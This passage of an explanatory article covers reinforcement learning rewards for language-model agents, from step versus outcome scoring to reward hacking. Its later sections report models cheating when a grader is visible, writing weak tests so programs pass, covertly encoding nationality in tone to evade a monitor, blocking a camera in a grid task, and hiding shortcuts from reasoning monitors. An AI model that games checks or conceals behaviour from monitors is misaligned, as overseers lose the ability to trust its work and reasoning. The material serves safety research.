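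| Reward model trained on outcomes | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Lightman and colleagues tested how well the reward models recognised good solutions, and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. A reward model that picks well among existing answers may still have weaknesses that a model in training can learn to exploit.

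The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and simple rules that checked the final answer and its format. The model's single-attempt accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. DeepSeek had also tried scoring steps but gave up, partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, since models judge them unreliably and people are too slow to label enough of them. DeepSeek expected the model in training to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer would take extra computation.

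These objections concern the quality of the step scores DeepSeek could get in practice, so they would not apply to a task where a program can score each step exactly.

### Partial credit for long runs

A score shared by every step of a run is less informative for training as runs get longer. A solution to a mathematics problem has between about 500 and 30,000 tokens. According to Zhang, agents often take between 10 and 100 turns, and in one software engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one mistake at turn 3 and fails, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty.

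Designers can make the score for a run more informative without scoring its steps. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents had to fix faults in real software, and the untrained model succeeded on 4% of tasks. Training with GRPO and a pass-or-fail score raised this to only 4.2%. When the score was the share of the project's tests that passed, success rose to 22%.

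GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so under a pass-or-fail score the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model succeeds on 4% of attempts at every task, 72% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. With partial credit, the model can still learn from groups with no full success, because an attempt that passes six tests out of ten scores higher than one that passes five.

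The quality of the tests mattered as well. When two language models wrote substitute tests, agents trained on them reached only 7.2% and 9.3%.

Wu and colleagues found much smaller differences on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency where an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The itinerary must follow common-sense rules and meet the customer's constraints, such as a budget. All the scores they compared apply to the complete run.

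| Score for a run | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Pass or fail | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Points for completing each group of rules | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Partial credit for each rule as well | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Partial credit at first, pass or fail later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, pass-or-fail scores never came first, but they were at most 3.3 points behind the best. With 1,000 test tasks, chance alone can easily produce a difference of two points, so these small gaps are weak evidence for the team's conclusion that pass-or-fail scores are not enough for long runs.

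Two other effects were larger. The 3-billion-weight model had a success rate of 25.9% when it practised only on hard requests, compared with 49.9% on a mixture of easy and hard ones, because successes on the hard requests were too rare for it to learn much. Partial credit also had a side effect in the largest model, whose average accuracy on seven sets of general knowledge questions fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7%. The model that got points for complete groups of rules scored 42.9%.

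### Credit for single turns

Researchers can also give agents separate credit for each turn, mainly by rewarding intermediate achievements directly or by estimating how much each turn changed the chance of final success.

*ERA* (2025) adds rewards for reaching subgoals and for good habits to the reward for success when training agents to do simulated household tasks. Together, the two extra rewards raised the success rate from 46% to 60%. Either one alone helped much less.

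However, more frequent rewards are not reliably better. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* compared three reward schedules in a text adventure game. A model trained with PPO won 41% of games when it got a reward about every ten steps. With a reward every three steps it won 29%, no more than before training, and with a reward at almost every step it won 58%. With RLOO, a relative of GRPO, the win rates on the same three schedules were 35%, 55% and 55%. An extra reward may also conflict with the real goal. *RSPO* (2026) therefore uses frequent rewards only to find promising runs, and the outcome score determines what the final model learns from them. This resembles the division between reward and fitness that Singh and colleagues proposed.

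Estimating each turn's effect avoids having to invent subgoals. Suppose three of four continuations succeed after an agent's third turn, but only one of four succeeds after its fourth. The fourth turn gets credit of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, even if the agent later recovered and completed the task. *TreeHCA* (2026) judges turns by the outcomes of their continuations in roughly this way, and did better overall than the methods it was compared with. *TRACE* (2026) divides a run at its tool calls and assigns credit to each segment, while the outcome score still comes from an automatic check of the final answer. Both follow the same idea as RUDDER.

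Zhang explains why such comparisons need care. Suppose a system sends half of an agent's runs to machine X and half to machine Y, and the records don't show which. The agent always uses command 1 on X and command 2 on Y, and it always succeeds. Two very different situations would produce these records:

- Command 1 works on both machines, and command 2 fails on X.
- Command 2 works on both machines, and command 1 fails on Y.

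Command 1 is better in the first situation and worse in the second, but a researcher cannot tell the two situations apart from such records, however many there are. The researcher has to restore the machine to the same state and try both commands. Giving the model the same text again is not enough, because a file may have changed in the meantime.

At each token, PPO estimates the result still to come, so it can also assign credit within a run. This helped on difficult text adventures, where a model that won 28% of games before training won 36% after GRPO and 72% after PPO. But in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that PPO did only about as well as GRPO on a set of tool-calling tasks when the agents had few turns. So did GiGPO, which compares actions taken in similar situations.

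### Better recovery, worse steps

Zhu and colleagues also measured what an agent learns about single steps from outcome scores. They put a model in the same situations before and after GRPO training and compared its next actions. In one task, the model had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. A program can calculate the exact value of every move in this task by working backwards. In the other task, the model wrote code over several turns, with tests after each turn.

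| | Frozen lake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a mistake, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a mistake, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

After training, the model was much better at recovering from mistakes, but its ordinary moves had not improved. During training on the coding task, the average score for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097.

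This is a reasonable response to the score. A mistake at turn 3 doesn't lower the agent's score if the agent repairs the damage by turn 10. It does hurt the score when turns are scarce, and the trained model's lead shrank or disappeared under tight limits. The mistake would do far more harm if the agent were moving money or deleting records. A designer who cares about such mistakes has to include them in the score for the run, or score the steps.

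Accurate step scores did help on the frozen lake, where the trained agents became more reliable under tight limits. But few real tasks have a program that can calculate the value of every action. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a simpler remedy, keeping the outcome score but varying the number of turns the agent may take during training. This improved performance at all the limits they tested and reduced the decline in the quality of individual steps.

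### Scoring a whole conversation

Developers of chat models have usually asked raters to compare single replies. That can favour a tutor who gives away the answer over one who asks a helpful question, because the question's benefit appears only later. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used comparisons between two complete conversations instead. In a simulated lesson where one model taught a topic to another, a teacher trained this way did better than teachers trained on preferences between single replies.

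### Any route to a high score

An outcome score can define a goal without specifying how to reach it, so the model can find a better method than its designers know. The score also rewards methods they would have forbidden. An agent that gets a point when a program passes its tests can earn it by writing a good program, writing one that recognises the tests, or changing the tests. Scoring well in a way the designer did not want is usually called *reward hacking*.

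Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it became willing to do such things when the researchers told it that a grader would score its work and made the grader visible.

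Developers can reduce reward hacking considerably. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested current models in 25 scenarios with an opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, but several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time. Such a test can count only cheating that its designers know how to recognise.

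### Approval in place of future rewards

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) look for a method that works against reward hacking even when the overseer can't recognise it. They distinguish *single-step* reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from *multi-step* reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. Multi-step hacking is harder to catch because each step may look innocent.

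Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest

r(s, a) + V(s′)

as in the Bellman equation. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. MONA sets the discount factor to 0, so later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, and the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that would earn reward in a later step.

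Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments that contain a known trick. They used the same step scores for both methods, so the only difference was whether rewards from later steps influenced earlier steps.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of them it passed. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a number is prime. Ten tests that all use prime numbers are correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them. Agents given ordinary training learned tricks like this and earned high scores, but their programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agents earned lower scores in training but wrote better programs. The pattern held over ten training runs of each kind.

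In a loan application experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little left over. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced this model's accuracy but not that of a MONA agent, which scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

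An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall. If the intended route takes 5 moves, it earns 0.95. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes into the hole might need 15 moves, but it earns 1.85. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

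In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still encoded it in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. The penalty for mentioning nationality therefore can't be the whole reason the model used a hidden code.

### What MONA gives up

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model continue from each rewritten application, and used the quality of its loan decision as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because a rewrite that leaked nationality led to better decisions. This is a concern for much of the work on agents, since *TreeHCA* and similar methods also score turns by what happens next. They may teach an agent faster, but they reward an early step that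 makes a later trick possible.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only a single step. In the coding environment, a model could still write a program that lists the expected answer to each test. A chat model could still tell users what they want to hear, and an agent has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. Larger steps leave fewer chances for multi-step tricks but are harder to judge.

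Looking only one step ahead can also reduce an agent's performance. In the first two environments, the agent lost only reward it should not have earned. In the camera environment, though, it did the task less consistently when Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. Letting it look somewhat further ahead restored its performance without leading it to block the camera, as long as the horizon was not too long.

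A larger drawback would be missing good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. None of their environments contains a strategy like this, so the experiments don't show how much performance MONA would lose by missing one. In early 2025 they advised against using the method for current systems and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

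### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Scoring steps can also hide the behaviour an overseer most needs to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model.

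*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

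A hypothetical example shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose a model succeeds half the time when it works honestly and every time when it takes a shortcut, but loses 0.3 points if its reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Average score for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 0 | 1 |

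The easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to take the shortcut without mentioning it. A larger penalty would make honest work score higher than a shortcut the model discloses, but an undisclosed shortcut would still score highest.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. But the change appeared in only one small run, and even at the end of it the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google says it avoids training models against monitors that read their reasoning, and it urges other companies to do the same.

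### Who judges, what they see and where later rewards go

"Process scoring" covers methods with quite different effects on safety. The table compares four of them.

| Step score | Who judges | What the score is based on | Does a later result change an earlier step's credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels in Lightman and colleagues' work | people | the written solution | no |
| Turn credit in *TreeHCA* | an automatic check | how continuations of the run end | yes |
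| Ordinary training in Farquhar and colleagues' coding test | a model, then the agent's own tests | the tests, then the program | yes |
| MONA in the same coding test | the same | the same | no |

The last two rows have the same judge and the same evidence, so only the final column explains the difference between the useless tests and the good ones. An engineer told that a model "gets feedback on every step" would not know which row applied.

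Blocking later rewards would not have been enough to prevent the problem in Google's run, because the penalty applied to text that the model could change without changing what it did. Human step labels could create the same pressure if a developer used them to train a model's private reasoning. A rater would mark down a stated plan to cheat but might miss an unstated one.

MONA avoids this only if the overseer judges the action itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. They warn that this could make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent would earn approval partly for being persuasive.
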